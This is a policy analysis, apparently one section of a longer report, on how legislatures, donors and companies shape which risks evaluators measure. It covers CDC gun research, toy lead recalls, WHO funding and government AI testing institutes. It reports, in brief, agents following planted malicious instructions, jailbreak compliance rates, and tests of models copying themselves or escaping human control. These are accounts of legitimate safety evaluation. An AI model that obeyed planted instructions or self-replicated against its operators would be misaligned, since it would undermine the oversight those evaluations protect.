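Taking away the choice of evaluator probably matters most, because a firm that can leave can threaten to stop paying. When bank examiners rotated, banks could not choose who examined them on a given visit, but they could still choose their charter, and state examiners stayed lenient. The evidence for the other conditions is thinner and comes mostly from single cases.

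Having many payers helps because the evaluator can withstand losing any one of them, but they can still act together through a trade association. It also doesn't help with work that none of them wants, as the cost of preparing for new reactors showed. Some industries have too few firms to spread the levy widely. In an industry of four firms, each pays 25% on average, more than Washington Mutual's share of the OTS's budget. The evaluator can partly protect itself by fixing its budget first, so that a firm's departure raises the others' bills, and by keeping enough in reserve to survive a dispute over payment.

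A formula fixed in law stops payers from bargaining over the rate every year. But a formula written for one technology can leave work on the next underfunded, and changing the formula takes an act of Congress.

Plant owners could not set the NRC's budget, and auditors and their clients could not set the PCAOB's, because someone other than the payers had to approve each budget. This arrangement also concentrates power in the approver. An industry that cannot threaten its evaluator directly can still lobby the legislators or officials who decide the total, and a single vote by them can affect the evaluator more than any one firm's failure to pay.

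## How do legislatures and donors steer which risks are measured?

Legislatures and donors steer an evaluation body mostly by deciding which harms it has the money to study, and seldom need to interfere with its verdicts. In 1996 the US Congress all but ended one health agency's research on gun injuries with a clause in a spending bill and a budget cut of $2.6 million. Donors to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, tie most of their gifts to named programmes, and the money has gone overwhelmingly to infectious disease. Certification is a small part of either agency's work, but both strongly influence which dangers researchers measure at all.

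### A clause in a spending bill

In the early 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, paid for research on gun injuries much as it did for research on car crashes. One study, published in 1993, linked keeping a gun at home to a higher risk of homicide there. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun owners' lobby, responded by pressing Congress to act, according to *The Dickey Amendment*, a briefing from APPD, an association of paediatric training directors.

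In 1996, Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, added a clause that stopped the CDC from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control" but did not forbid research. *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* recounts that Congress also cut the agency's budget by $2.6 million, exactly the amount it had been spending on firearm research, and gave the money to research on brain injuries. CDC officials treated the clause and the cut together as a ban on firearm research.

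The restriction might have done less damage if it had clearly banned campaigning. But nobody had defined advocacy, and a finding that guns at home are dangerous can sound like an argument for gun control. Officials who misjudged what was allowed risked losing the rest of the injury budget. By 2011 Congress had extended similar wording to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Dickey later changed his mind, and in 2012 he and Mark Rosenberg, who had run the CDC's injury centre, jointly called for the research to resume.

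Federal spending on gun violence studies averaged less than $500,000 a year from 2005 to 2015, according to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers guns. Publication of gun violence research also suffered. In *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020) counted about 1,600 American papers and calculated their share of all papers in the relevant fields. They used a statistical model to find the years in which the trend changed, which included 1996.

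| Period | Yearly change in gun violence papers as a share of all papers |
|---|---|
| 1984 to 1996 | +18% |
| 1996 to 2002 | +3%, not distinguishable from zero |
| 2002 to 2011 | −8% |
| 2011 to 2018 | +20% |

Between 2002 and 2011 the share fell by more than half. The timing is consistent with the clause having caused the decline, but American gun homicides also dropped steeply in the 1990s, which may have made the subject seem less urgent. And the share began to recover in 2011, eight years before Congress restored the money.

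### Gun deaths compared with other causes of death

In *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence*, a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*, Stark and Shah (2017) estimated how much research gun violence would be expected to receive given its death toll. Using the 30 leading causes of death in the United States from 2004 to 2014, they fitted one line relating death rate to federal research funding and another relating death rate to number of publications.

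Gun violence research would have received about $1.4 billion between 2004 and 2015 if its funding had tracked deaths the way funding for other leading causes of death did. It received $22 million, or 1.6% of that. Researchers published 1,738 papers on gun violence, 4.5% of the predicted 38,897. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, killed about as many people, but gun violence research received only 0.7% as much funding as sepsis research.

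The line is only a rough guide to how much research a cause of death deserves. Laboratory research on cancer or heart disease costs more than a survey of gun owners, and Stark and Shah had to match causes of death to research topics by hand. Relative to deaths, gun violence had the fewest publications in their ranking, but falls had even less funding. Congress never passed a clause about falls, and injuries generally attract little research money, so the clause on guns probably accounts for only part of the gap.

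### Money returns after mass shootings

Congress and the White House returned to gun violence research mainly after mass shootings. In January 2013, a month after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, President Obama told the CDC and other health agencies to study gun violence. The NIH then used the word "firearm" in a call for research proposals for the first time, according to *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*, but Congress still gave the CDC no money for the work.

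In March 2018, five weeks after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Congress attached a note to a spending bill. The note acknowledged the health secretary's view that the CDC had the authority to study the causes of gun violence. The same bill included more than $658 million for injury prevention at the CDC, and over 73% of that money went to the opioid crisis, Good Morning America reported.

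Congress restored funding for gun research in a December 2019 spending bill. The House had voted for $25 million for the CDC and the same amount for behavioural research at the NIH, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (2019). The final bill gave each agency $12.5 million and left the Dickey clause in place. Congress had never formally prohibited the research, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Federal Spending Bill Contains Money for Gun Related Research* (2019) pointed out.

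Clinical trials on gun violence rose by 90% and publications by 86% between 2017–2019 and 2020–2022, according to HealthDay's *U.S. research into gun violence is growing, thanks to new federal funding*. The funding explains less of this growth than the headline implies. Chien and colleagues found that the share of papers on gun violence was already growing by 20% a year before 2019, and three more years at that rate would have produced a rise of about 75%. The increase in trials is better evidence of the funding's effect, since trials are expensive and hard to run without a grant.

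The source of funding also affects which gun deaths researchers study. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, kept funding gun research after 1996. In *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that 57% of papers funded by health agencies dealt with suicide, compared with 7% of those funded by the justice institute. Suicides make up roughly 60% of American gun deaths. The 7% is based on only 60 papers, but the difference is much too large to be chance. When Congress scared the health agencies away from gun research, it probably hurt research on suicide the most.

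The return of funding may not last. Stolberg (2026) reported in *The New York Times*, in *Trump administration guts efforts to prevent gun violence, suppressing reports*, that by July 2026 the administration had funded no new gun research beyond grants it inherited. It had not awarded any of the $12.9 million in grants that the Biden administration announced in 2024. Yet Congress had approved another $12.5 million for each agency that February, according to the *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, a consortium of social science associations. The House and the president had wanted to give the CDC nothing for this research. The House bill for 2027 would end the CDC's share, according to NACCHO, an association of local health departments.

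NPR's *With CDC injury prevention team gutted* reported that in April 2025 the administration also laid off entire teams at the CDC's injury centre, including those working on falls and car crashes. The layoffs included the team working on brain injuries, the subject to which Congress moved the gun research money in 1996.

### Lead paint on toys

Scandals can raise an agency's budget as quickly as lobbying can cut it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees thousands of kinds of household goods, shrank from nearly 1,000 staff in 1980 to about 400 in 2007. That summer, companies recalled millions of toys, many made in China, including Thomas the Tank Engine trains and Fisher-Price figures, because of lead paint. Reporters found that the commission had one full-time toy tester.

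Congress raised the commission's funding from $63 million in 2007 to $118 million by 2010. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which passed the House by 424 votes to 1, cut the limit for lead in paint from 600 parts per million to 90 and required independent laboratories to test children's products. The scandal therefore changed both which risks the commission covered and how severe a risk had to be to count.

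The recalled toys already broke the old lead limit, but the commission had lacked the staff to catch them. American children mostly get lead poisoning from old paint and dust at home, not from toys. The new law set tight deadlines for rules on children's products, and commission officials complained in 2009 that meeting them had delayed other safety work.

Interest faded within about three years. Makers of handmade toys and owners of second-hand shops protested about the cost of the rules, and in 2011 Congress loosened them, exempting most used goods from the lead limits. The commission received $118 million in 2014, the same as in 2010 but worth about 8% less after inflation. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed abolishing the commission and moving its work into the health department.

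Congress funded work on the hazards behind the last scandal, and hazards that had not yet made the news in 2008 gained much less. The increase could still be read as a success, because the commission kept most of its larger budget and toys are probably safer.

### Why yearly budgets favour recent and visible harms

In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described the rise and fall of public attention to a problem as the "issue-attention cycle". A shocking event alarms the public, politicians promise to act, people learn what a solution would cost, and their attention drifts to something else. Yearly budgets follow this cycle closely because legislators reconsider the money while the public's mood is still changing.

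Legislators also get little credit for preventing harm. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a natural disaster but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Legislators who want to be re-elected therefore have a reason to put off spending until after a disaster, and presumably until after toxic toys have hurt children.

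Slow harms have a further disadvantage because they take years to measure. Suppose each yearly vote has a 15% chance of ending a project. A one-year study that is already funded is safe, but a five-year study has to survive four more votes, and its chance of doing so is 0.85⁴, or about 52%. A sensible manager will lean towards short studies, which find more burns and broken bones than cancers, even if no legislator has expressed a view on which risks to measure.

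Each budget usually starts from the previous year's, which gives existing programmes an advantage over new ones. This partly offsets fading attention, as it did for the toy money, but it makes work on new hazards harder to fund between crises.

Annual votes also let legislatures change funding quickly. Congress nearly doubled the product safety commission's budget in three years, while the FDA's five-year fee agreements would have been slow to adjust. A body that deals with fast-changing risks, such as a government institute that tests AI models, might want that speed and also need funding that continues after news coverage fades.

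### Who decides what WHO works on

WHO coordinates the response to epidemics, sets health standards, tracks disease and vets vaccines and medicines that UN agencies buy. When it began in 1948, its members funded it entirely through dues based on each country's wealth and population, according to AFP. Members decide together how to spend the dues, but they and other donors can also make voluntary gifts, which they usually earmark for particular programmes.

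WHO's member states refused for years to raise their dues, and voluntary contributions grew from 25% of its budget in 1971 to more than 75% in 2008. In 2025, WHO's revenue was $3.1 billion, 83% of it voluntary, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*. Only 8% of the voluntary contributions for its main programmes were flexible or restricted only to a broad theme.

*WHO's budgetary allocations and burden of disease* (Stuckler, King and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2008) compared the agency's spending with the ill health that different conditions cause. It sorted the budget lines into three groups and split each by source of money. The table's burden figures are for 2004 and come from *Overview of research activities associated with the World Health Organization*. They count years of life lost to early death plus years lived with disability.

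| | Infectious, maternal and nutritional conditions | Non-communicable diseases, such as cancer and diabetes | Injuries and violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of global ill health | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Share of spending from dues | 61% | 38% | 1% |
| Share of spending from gifts | 91% | 8% | 1% |

WHO's donors gave most of their money to infections, while the members' joint decisions matched the burden of disease much more closely. More than four-fifths of the gifts from member states came from rich countries that received little of WHO's help. Those governments also vote on the dues, so part of the difference may arise because each country funds its own priorities when it gives alone but has to agree with poorer countries in the assembly.

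Vaccines account for much of the gap. WHO put $14.3 million from dues and $512.4 million from gifts into immunisation and vaccine development. Stuckler and colleagues also found that WHO divided its money in nearly the same way in Africa, where about three-quarters of deaths were from infectious disease, and the Western Pacific, where almost three-quarters were from non-communicable disease.

Stuckler's team assumed that the roughly one-third of the budget not meant for any particular disease was split in the same proportions as the rest. The result does not seem to depend on this assumption. *Who Sets the Global Health Research Agenda?* gives figures for 2008 and 2009 that leave out spending not tied to a disease. In those figures, dues provided about $3 for infections for every dollar they provided for non-communicable disease, and gifts provided about $15.

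It is harder to say how much of this the donors caused. If members knew that donors would pay for vaccines, they could sensibly spend the dues on diabetes. Without the gifts, members would surely have moved some of the dues to vaccines. The comparison therefore overstates how differently members and donors would spend a budget of their own.

Whether spending should match disease burden is also debatable. Stuckler and colleagues acknowledge that an infection such as SARS can cause almost no illness one year and a great deal the next. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, adds that proportional spending ignores how severely each patient suffers and how much good the money would do. In 2019, back and neck pain caused 3.4% of the world's total disease burden, and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%, yet few people would spend nearly equal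 sums on the two groups. A vaccine that costs a few dollars and prevents a child's death may do more good for the money than almost anything WHO could do about heart disease.

These objections are good reasons to spend more than 40% on infections, but they do less to explain why injuries, which make up 12% of the burden, received about 1% of everyone's spending.

### Higher dues and the American exit

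In 2022 WHO's members agreed to raise their dues in steps to cover half of the core budget by 2030–2031, up from 16% in 2020–2021. They have since approved two increases of 20%, the second in May 2025, according to WHO (2025). WHO can spend dues where it thinks the need is greatest, but its *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) reports that slower payment made the agency rely more on highly earmarked gifts.

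President Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States, the largest donor, would leave WHO. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and a year later it was still nearly $1 billion short. It cut its headquarters departments from 67 to 36 and its workforce by almost 10%, to 8,569 people. The smaller budget also brings WHO closer to its target of 50% funding from dues without any extra money, because the same dues make up a share about a quarter larger.

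Some of the cuts affected what WHO can detect and study. It gave up scientific leadership of trial networks for tuberculosis and newborn health, and moved some disease surveillance to Germany. Support for its emergency fund fell by more than 30% in 2025. On 17 May 2026 it declared an international emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda, and Britain told its executive board that the emergency programme did not seem to have enough money. WHO describes some of the work it dropped as no longer strategically relevant, which may be true, but it is not well placed to judge that just after losing its largest donor.

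Higher dues would not have prevented the damage, because the United States stopped paying both its dues and its gifts. It accounted for three-quarters of the dues that went unpaid for 2025. Dues protect an agency from narrow instructions much better than from the loss of a large member.

### Who should choose the risks?

The best argument for letting legislatures choose is that someone has to weigh one harm against another, and voters can remove legislators. Scientists can estimate how many people die from guns and from falls, but how much to spend on each also depends on what people value. On this view, Congress was entitled to stop paying for gun research, however useful it was.

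NRA-ILA (2025), the NRA's lobbying arm, defends the 1996 clause as a bar on political advocacy and accuses the CDC of having campaigned for gun control with taxpayers' money. A legislature may reasonably forbid its agencies to campaign, but that defence does not cover the $2.6 million, which had been paying for research. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, offers a different defence, that gun violence is a matter for the police, not public health. Voters can judge that claim only if somebody collects the evidence. The administration he serves in has also taken down finished work, including a report on laws that let courts temporarily remove guns from dangerous people.

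Donors can pay for work that no government or company wants to fund, as they do for METR and other independent AI evaluators. In 2018, when Congress was still giving the CDC no money for gun research, the Laura and John Arnold Foundation put up $20 million for it. In a study reported by HealthDay, 16% of gun violence papers had money from the NIH, 11% from the CDC, and 38% from other sources such as private foundations. Donors also paid for most of WHO's vaccine work during years when its members would not raise their dues.

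But donors don't answer to the people whose health depends on their choices. Health ministers in poorer countries have complained that earmarked gifts impose the priorities of powerful states and institutions on them. A voter in Ohio can vote against a congressman who blocks gun research, but a patient with diabetes in Manila has no say in what rich governments or the Gates Foundation give to WHO.

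Legislatures and donors also fail at different speeds. Congress's 1996 reversal lasted 23 years, partly because stopping the research also stopped the findings that might have persuaded Congress to restart it. WHO's donors kept its agenda narrow for decades, and then one donor's departure forced WHO to shrink in little more than a year. Multi-year budgets would help protect research from reversals like the one in Congress, and fewer earmarks, more donors and larger reserves would help bodies that depend on donors, as WHO does.

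When legislatures and donors both fund research, one can cover some of the risks the other neglects, as long as they do not neglect the same ones. This works better for single studies than for the routine data collection those studies depend on. Foundations can pay a university to study gun suicides, but the national records of who was shot, where and how come from the government. The CDC still keeps those records, though Sarah DeGue, who worked in its violence prevention division for 17 years before the layoffs, told *The New York Times* that it no longer has the staff to do anything with them.

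## Who pays for government AI institutes, and which risks do they test?

Taxpayers fund the government institutes that test AI models, and the institutes concentrate on national security threats such as hacking and biological weapons. The companies whose models are tested pay no fees, but they decide who sees an unreleased model and set most of the thresholds for what counts as dangerous. The British and American governments both changed their institutes' remits in 2025. Those changes suggest that politics largely determines which harms an institute looks for, while evidence has more influence on which of those harms it treats as most urgent.

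### What the institutes do

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or of what a determined user can make it do. Evaluators may give a model hacking puzzles and count how many it solves, or ask specialists to spend days trying to get past its safeguards. They may also compare how well people do a task with the model and with only an internet search. These comparisons come closest to measuring real danger, but they are slow and expensive.

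The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its main work as testing leading models before their release, informing policymakers and funding research, including more than £15 million in grants to outsiders. It has evaluated more than 30 advanced models, according to an admiring article by a Google public policy fellow, published by the Washington think tank CEPA. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and tests models and writes voluntary guidance. Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model.

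### AISI's budget

The British government committed £100 million in 2023 to the task force that became AISI. The institute's later budgets come from DSIT, the science department that housed it.

| Period | Public money for AISI |
|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66m |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m a year, £240m in total |
| Announced in October 2026 | an extra £120m |

The plan was therefore a small cut followed by a freeze. With inflation at 2%, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about 6% less than in 2026/27. Then, on 24 October 2026, the government announced the additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gave no dates for the money. If the institute spends it all by 2029/30, its four-year budget will rise by half, to £360 million.

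This funding formula gives AISI no financial reason to go easy on a company. Its income does not depend on how many models it tests or what it finds, and developers have no fee they could take to another evaluator. A multi-year settlement also protects slow studies better than the annual votes that American agencies face.

The institute depends on a single funder, the government, which has other aims for AI. The institute's £240 million came out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The plan is mainly about building AI and spreading its use, and the £2 billion also pays for a twentyfold expansion of computing power for researchers. A government that hopes AI will bring economic growth might not welcome bad news about it.

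On 29 November, a month after the new funding, AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They stressed their uncertainty, but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read the passage to a committee of MPs the next day and published the letter.

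### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI) and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and on cyber-attacks, and gained a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Because AISI was a directorate inside a government department, ministers could make these changes without asking Parliament.

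The change was smaller than it sounded. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before the new name, lists four priorities:

- misuse, mainly for chemical, biological and cyber attacks;
- effects on society, such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs;
- systems that act on their own in ways that might limit human oversight;
- the strength of the safeguards that companies build into their models.

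Bias is not on the list, although the institute had published an early case study of how chatbots' career advice varied with a person's background. Its team studying effects on society had begun to consider criminal misuse. So the renaming mostly ended work on bias that AISI was already neglecting, and gave more prominence to its work on criminal misuse.

AISI said it chose its priorities by looking for risks with the greatest potential for harm, subjects on which a government has special expertise, and gaps left by other evaluators. Governments know more than outsiders about weapons and hostile states, so the second criterion would lead even an impartial government institute to lean towards national security.

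### How AISI divides its effort

The department's budget has a single line for AISI, so outsiders have to infer the split between harms from what the institute publishes.

| Type of harm | Examples of AISI's work |
|---|---|
| Cyber | Hacking tests; an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which warned that it could break into critical infrastructure |
| Chemical and biological | Tests of GPT-5 that found over a dozen weaknesses through which users could have obtained help with biological weapons |
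| Loss of control | Tests of whether models can copy themselves; the letter to the prime minister and a guide to AI that builds AI |
| Social | Research on persuasion and on people who turn to chatbots for emotional support |

According to CEPA, AISI found weaknesses in GPT-5 before its release in 2025, and OpenAI fixed them in time. AISI published its evaluation of Mythos within a week of Anthropic deciding that the model was too dangerous to release. These are the institute's best-known tests, and both concern national security.

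AISI's published work probably understates the share of its effort that goes into research on weapons. The institute explains in an essay that mapping how someone might cause mass harm requires very sensitive information, so it presumably holds back more of its biological work than of its surveys on chatbots.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. This risk has become more prominent since the renaming, even though Kyle's announcement emphasised weapons and crime. The day after the directors wrote their letter, the AI Security Institute published its *Technical primer* on how companies use AI to build AI. The primer describes a loop in which more capable models do more of the research that produces even more capable ones. This could outpace evaluators' ability to measure what models can do, though the primer also says progress might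 slow.

Social harms still receive attention, but less of it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers emotional dependence on chatbots alongside weapons and hacking, and cites a survey in which about a third of British adults had used AI for emotional support or company. A survey costs much less than a laboratory study of whether a model helps novices with biology, so the number of publications on a subject is a poor measure of its funding.

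### A small American budget

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). NIST may spend less. At the October 2026 exchange rate, AISI's ordinary budget is about eight times that limit.

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, that would put CAISI into law. The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this too little for everything the centre would have to do, and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman also favoured a higher figure but wanted to settle it later.

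Six years at $20 million a year is $120 million, less than the roughly $161 million that Britain added to AISI's budget in one announcement. Authorising money also only permits spending, and another committee in each chamber decides how much an agency gets. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five spending bills for the 2027 fiscal year on 12 November, six weeks after that year began. In the summary of its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee supports AI research at NIST and two other agencies as a way "to enhance American competitiveness". That wording allows safety tests but does not make them the purpose of the money.

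### What changed when the US institute changed its name

CAISI began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. Its early plans covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it and gave it new priorities that left out individual rights. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, to look for security flaws and hostile influence in foreign AI systems, and to help protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

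The centre's best-known evaluation since then is a September 2025 comparison of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models. CAISI found that AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

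CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. So the centre went on testing for political bias, but for bias towards a rival government. The security flaws it found could well matter to anyone who uses DeepSeek, whatever the reason for the tests. But this work does not show how an American model would perform on a political subject that the administration cares less about.

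CAISI has also tested American systems, including OpenAI's, under voluntary agreements. Since June 2026 the United States has also run a classified benchmarking process, according to CEPA. Outsiders cannot see which harms the government measures in that process or how strict its standards are, though secrecy may be sensible when the subject is weapons.

The House bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte is also working on a draft law that would combine legal status for CAISI with a ban on many state AI laws. If Congress passes the whole package, it will be hard to separate the effects of CAISI's funding from those of the new rules, just as it was hard to separate the effects of the FDA's fees from those of its deadlines.

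### The companies control access

OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to let AISI test their models before release. The agreements are voluntary, so a company that disliked a result could refuse the next test.

An institute can buy access only to models already on sale. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, it chose to give AISI access to judge the model's safety. No other evaluator outside the United States had that access.

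Time limits also affect which harms an institute can find. In its *Early lessons* essay, the AI Security Institute sorts its tests into three tiers. It can finish and report the quickest, which are automated, within one or two weeks. Manual testing by specialists takes another week or two. The deepest studies, which can include comparisons of people working with and without the model, take several weeks.

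If a company hands over a model ten days before launch, the institute can run its automatic tests, which it says have low accuracy and are a weak guide to the most a model can do. It will probably have to skip the human studies, so it may miss a danger that appears only when a person works with the model for weeks. The company may be hurrying because of a rival's launch, without intending to limit the testing.

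There is no good evidence that fear of losing access makes the institutes lenient. AISI published an alarming evaluation of Mythos and, according to CEPA, has found major gaps in every leading model it tested. A problem found before release also does a company little harm if it can fix it quietly, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The pressure to be lenient would be greater if a bad result meant a long delay, and nobody has published a case in which an institute's finding stopped a major launch against the developer's wishes.

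On 30 November, Burnham proposed four principles to the MPs, including independent verification by experts who might work inside the AI companies. The transcript is in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* by Byrne (2026), one of the MPs. Byrne complained at the hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about it. Experts inside a company would see more than outsiders do, but the company could still remove them unless the law gave them a right to be there and to publish.

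### Credits for the biosecurity lab

In October 2026 the UK government also announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million, which could be two-thirds of the total. As Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out, the companies are giving credits and model access instead of cash. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives the details:

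| Company | What it will provide |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £100m in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100m in model credits, model access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration, and possibly access to its Gemini and scientific models |
| Basecamp Research, a British AI company | Access to its biology models, and expertise |

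A credit is worth less to the lab than cash because the lab cannot use it to hire a virologist, rent a laboratory, or buy a competitor's model. The credit also costs the company less than its face value, because the price of using a model includes the company's margin.

Credits will give the lab's scientists a reason to choose projects that use a lot of AI, even where a cheaper method would work. The scientists may also come to rely on two companies' models, which would make it awkward to report that those models help people make weapons. The lab's remit includes biological risks that advances in AI make possible. It will also work with the British medicines regulator on how to regulate AI-designed medicines, in which its donors may have a commercial interest.

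None of this has happened, and the lab is too new to have a record. It will not test models to reach a verdict on them, at least at first, because its initial work is on detecting outbreaks and speeding up vaccines and treatments. Having two competing donors also leaves it less exposed than having one would. The lab would depend on the companies even if it paid full price, because it could not use the most capable biology models without their permission. It will be an independent non-profit, separate from AISI, whose own budget does not include these credits. A useful check in a few years would be whether the lab has published anything its donors disliked.

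### Brussels and Singapore

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, relies less on developers' goodwill. The EU budget funds it, and from August 2026 the AI Act lets the Commission demand information about, and access to, general-purpose models and fine companies that refuse. A developer that wants to sell in Europe therefore cannot simply stop cooperating. The office has had less technical capacity than AISI, however, and in 2025 it invited contractors to bid for about €9 million of work on safety tests.

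Its list of risks comes from the law and from a code of practice that the Commission approved in 2025. The code lists four: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The first three overlap with AISI's priorities, while manipulation has a firmer place on the EU's list than social harms have on AISI's. Companies must also consider risks to fundamental rights, which the US government removed from its institute's list.

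Singapore's institute grew out of a university research centre with S$50 million in public funding. One of the centre's funders, the government's media and technology authority, ran a contest in late 2024. People from nine Asian countries tried to get four language models to produce cultural stereotypes, in English and in their own languages. Singapore's government paid for these tests of bias a few months before Britain's government told AISI not to focus on bias.

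A model that stereotypes people does so whoever pays for the test, so the models alone cannot explain the difference between the British and Singaporean tests. The type of funding cannot explain it either, because taxpayers paid in both countries. Bias may be a more pressing problem in Singapore because the country has several official languages and ethnic communities, while companies train most models mainly on English text.

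### Do priorities follow the budget-holder or the danger?

The timing of the 2025 changes suggests that the governments funding the institutes drove them, rather than new evidence about the risks. British ministers dropped bias as a subject that February, though nobody had found that AI systems had become less biased. Three days earlier, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris. The US institute's remit changed within five months of a new president taking office. Funding for American research on gun injuries similarly stopped while the deaths continued.

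The October 2026 package also shows what a government prefers to fund. It included £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for AISI and £130 million for two cyber-defence schemes, but only £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs. Much of the security money will buy defences rather than measurement, so these figures exaggerate the gap in funding for measurement. But many more British people are likely to notice AI's effect on their work than to encounter a biological weapon.

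Evidence may explain why biological and cyber risks stayed on the list in both countries, under governments that disagreed about much else. As models improved, these risks became easier to demonstrate, and AISI's tests of GPT-5 and Mythos found weaknesses. AISI's new money followed security incidents in tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Officials may have been responding to the evidence, or to the headlines, as Congress did after the toy recalls of 2007. In this case, both gave them reason to fund tests of the same risks.

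The directors' letter is harder to classify. The 2025 remit did not emphasise loss of control, and the warning was awkward for a government that wanted growth from AI, so the institute seems to have been following its evidence. But Burnham had said in September that he would put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency, and the letter helped him make that case. Warnings can also increase an institute's budget, though AISI had won the extra £120 million before it sent this one.

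The two explanations probably apply to different decisions. Ministers took bias off the list and put crime on it without citing new evidence for either change. Within that list, AISI's staff seem to have shifted effort towards the risks their tests showed were getting worse. A clearer test would be a harm that ministers had no interest in even as evidence about it grew. Emotional dependence on chatbots may be one, and AISI did study it, which is mildly encouraging.

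### Who decides how bad is too bad

The institutes have much less say over how severe a risk must be to count as unacceptable than over which risks to test. AISI can report that a model solved a hacking task or provided dangerous information, but others decide whether that is acceptable. It does not pass or fail models, and it has argued that the science is too young for an evaluator to certify that a system is safe.

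In most cases the developer decides what level of risk is unacceptable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out the level at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a framework that describes dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and the safeguards that a model with those capabilities needs. Each company wrote its own definitions, decides whether a model meets them, and can revise them. The European code also leaves companies to define the level of risk they accept, though they must justify it. The AI Act sets a numerical threshold for the computing power used in training, above which the law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. This threshold is easy to check, but it doesn't measure how much harm a model could do.

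Letting developers set the first thresholds makes some sense, because they know their systems best and a legal threshold from 2023 would probably be outdated by now. But a company loses revenue when its own model crosses a threshold, so it has a motive to read borderline results generously. The auditors in Gujarat had the same motive, though they were at least applying limits written by the regulator.

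AISI argued in *Early lessons* that governments have a significant role in setting thresholds. It had begun to work out which capabilities should trigger action, aiming to define in advance which test results would cross a threshold, but it has no power to impose thresholds on companies. Burnham's proposal for independent experts to check that developers manage their risks effectively has the same gap, because someone would still need to tell the experts how much risk is too much.

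## Who pays for non-governmental AI evaluators, and which risks do they test?

Donors fund METR and Epoch AI, two of the best-known private AI evaluators. Apollo Research and Gray Swan charge for their work, and their customers are often the companies whose models they test. All four mostly measure what AI systems can do, whether people could lose control of them and how easily attackers can misuse them. Even METR, which takes no money from AI companies, relies on free access to their models.

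### METR's donors

METR began as a team inside another non-profit and became independent in December 2023. Its first large grant came in October 2024 through The Audacious Project, which pools money from several donors. The donors committed about $38 million to METR and RAND, a research institute, to test AI for dangerous capabilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts its own share at about $17 million. In November 2025, METR (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, though some may be for later years.

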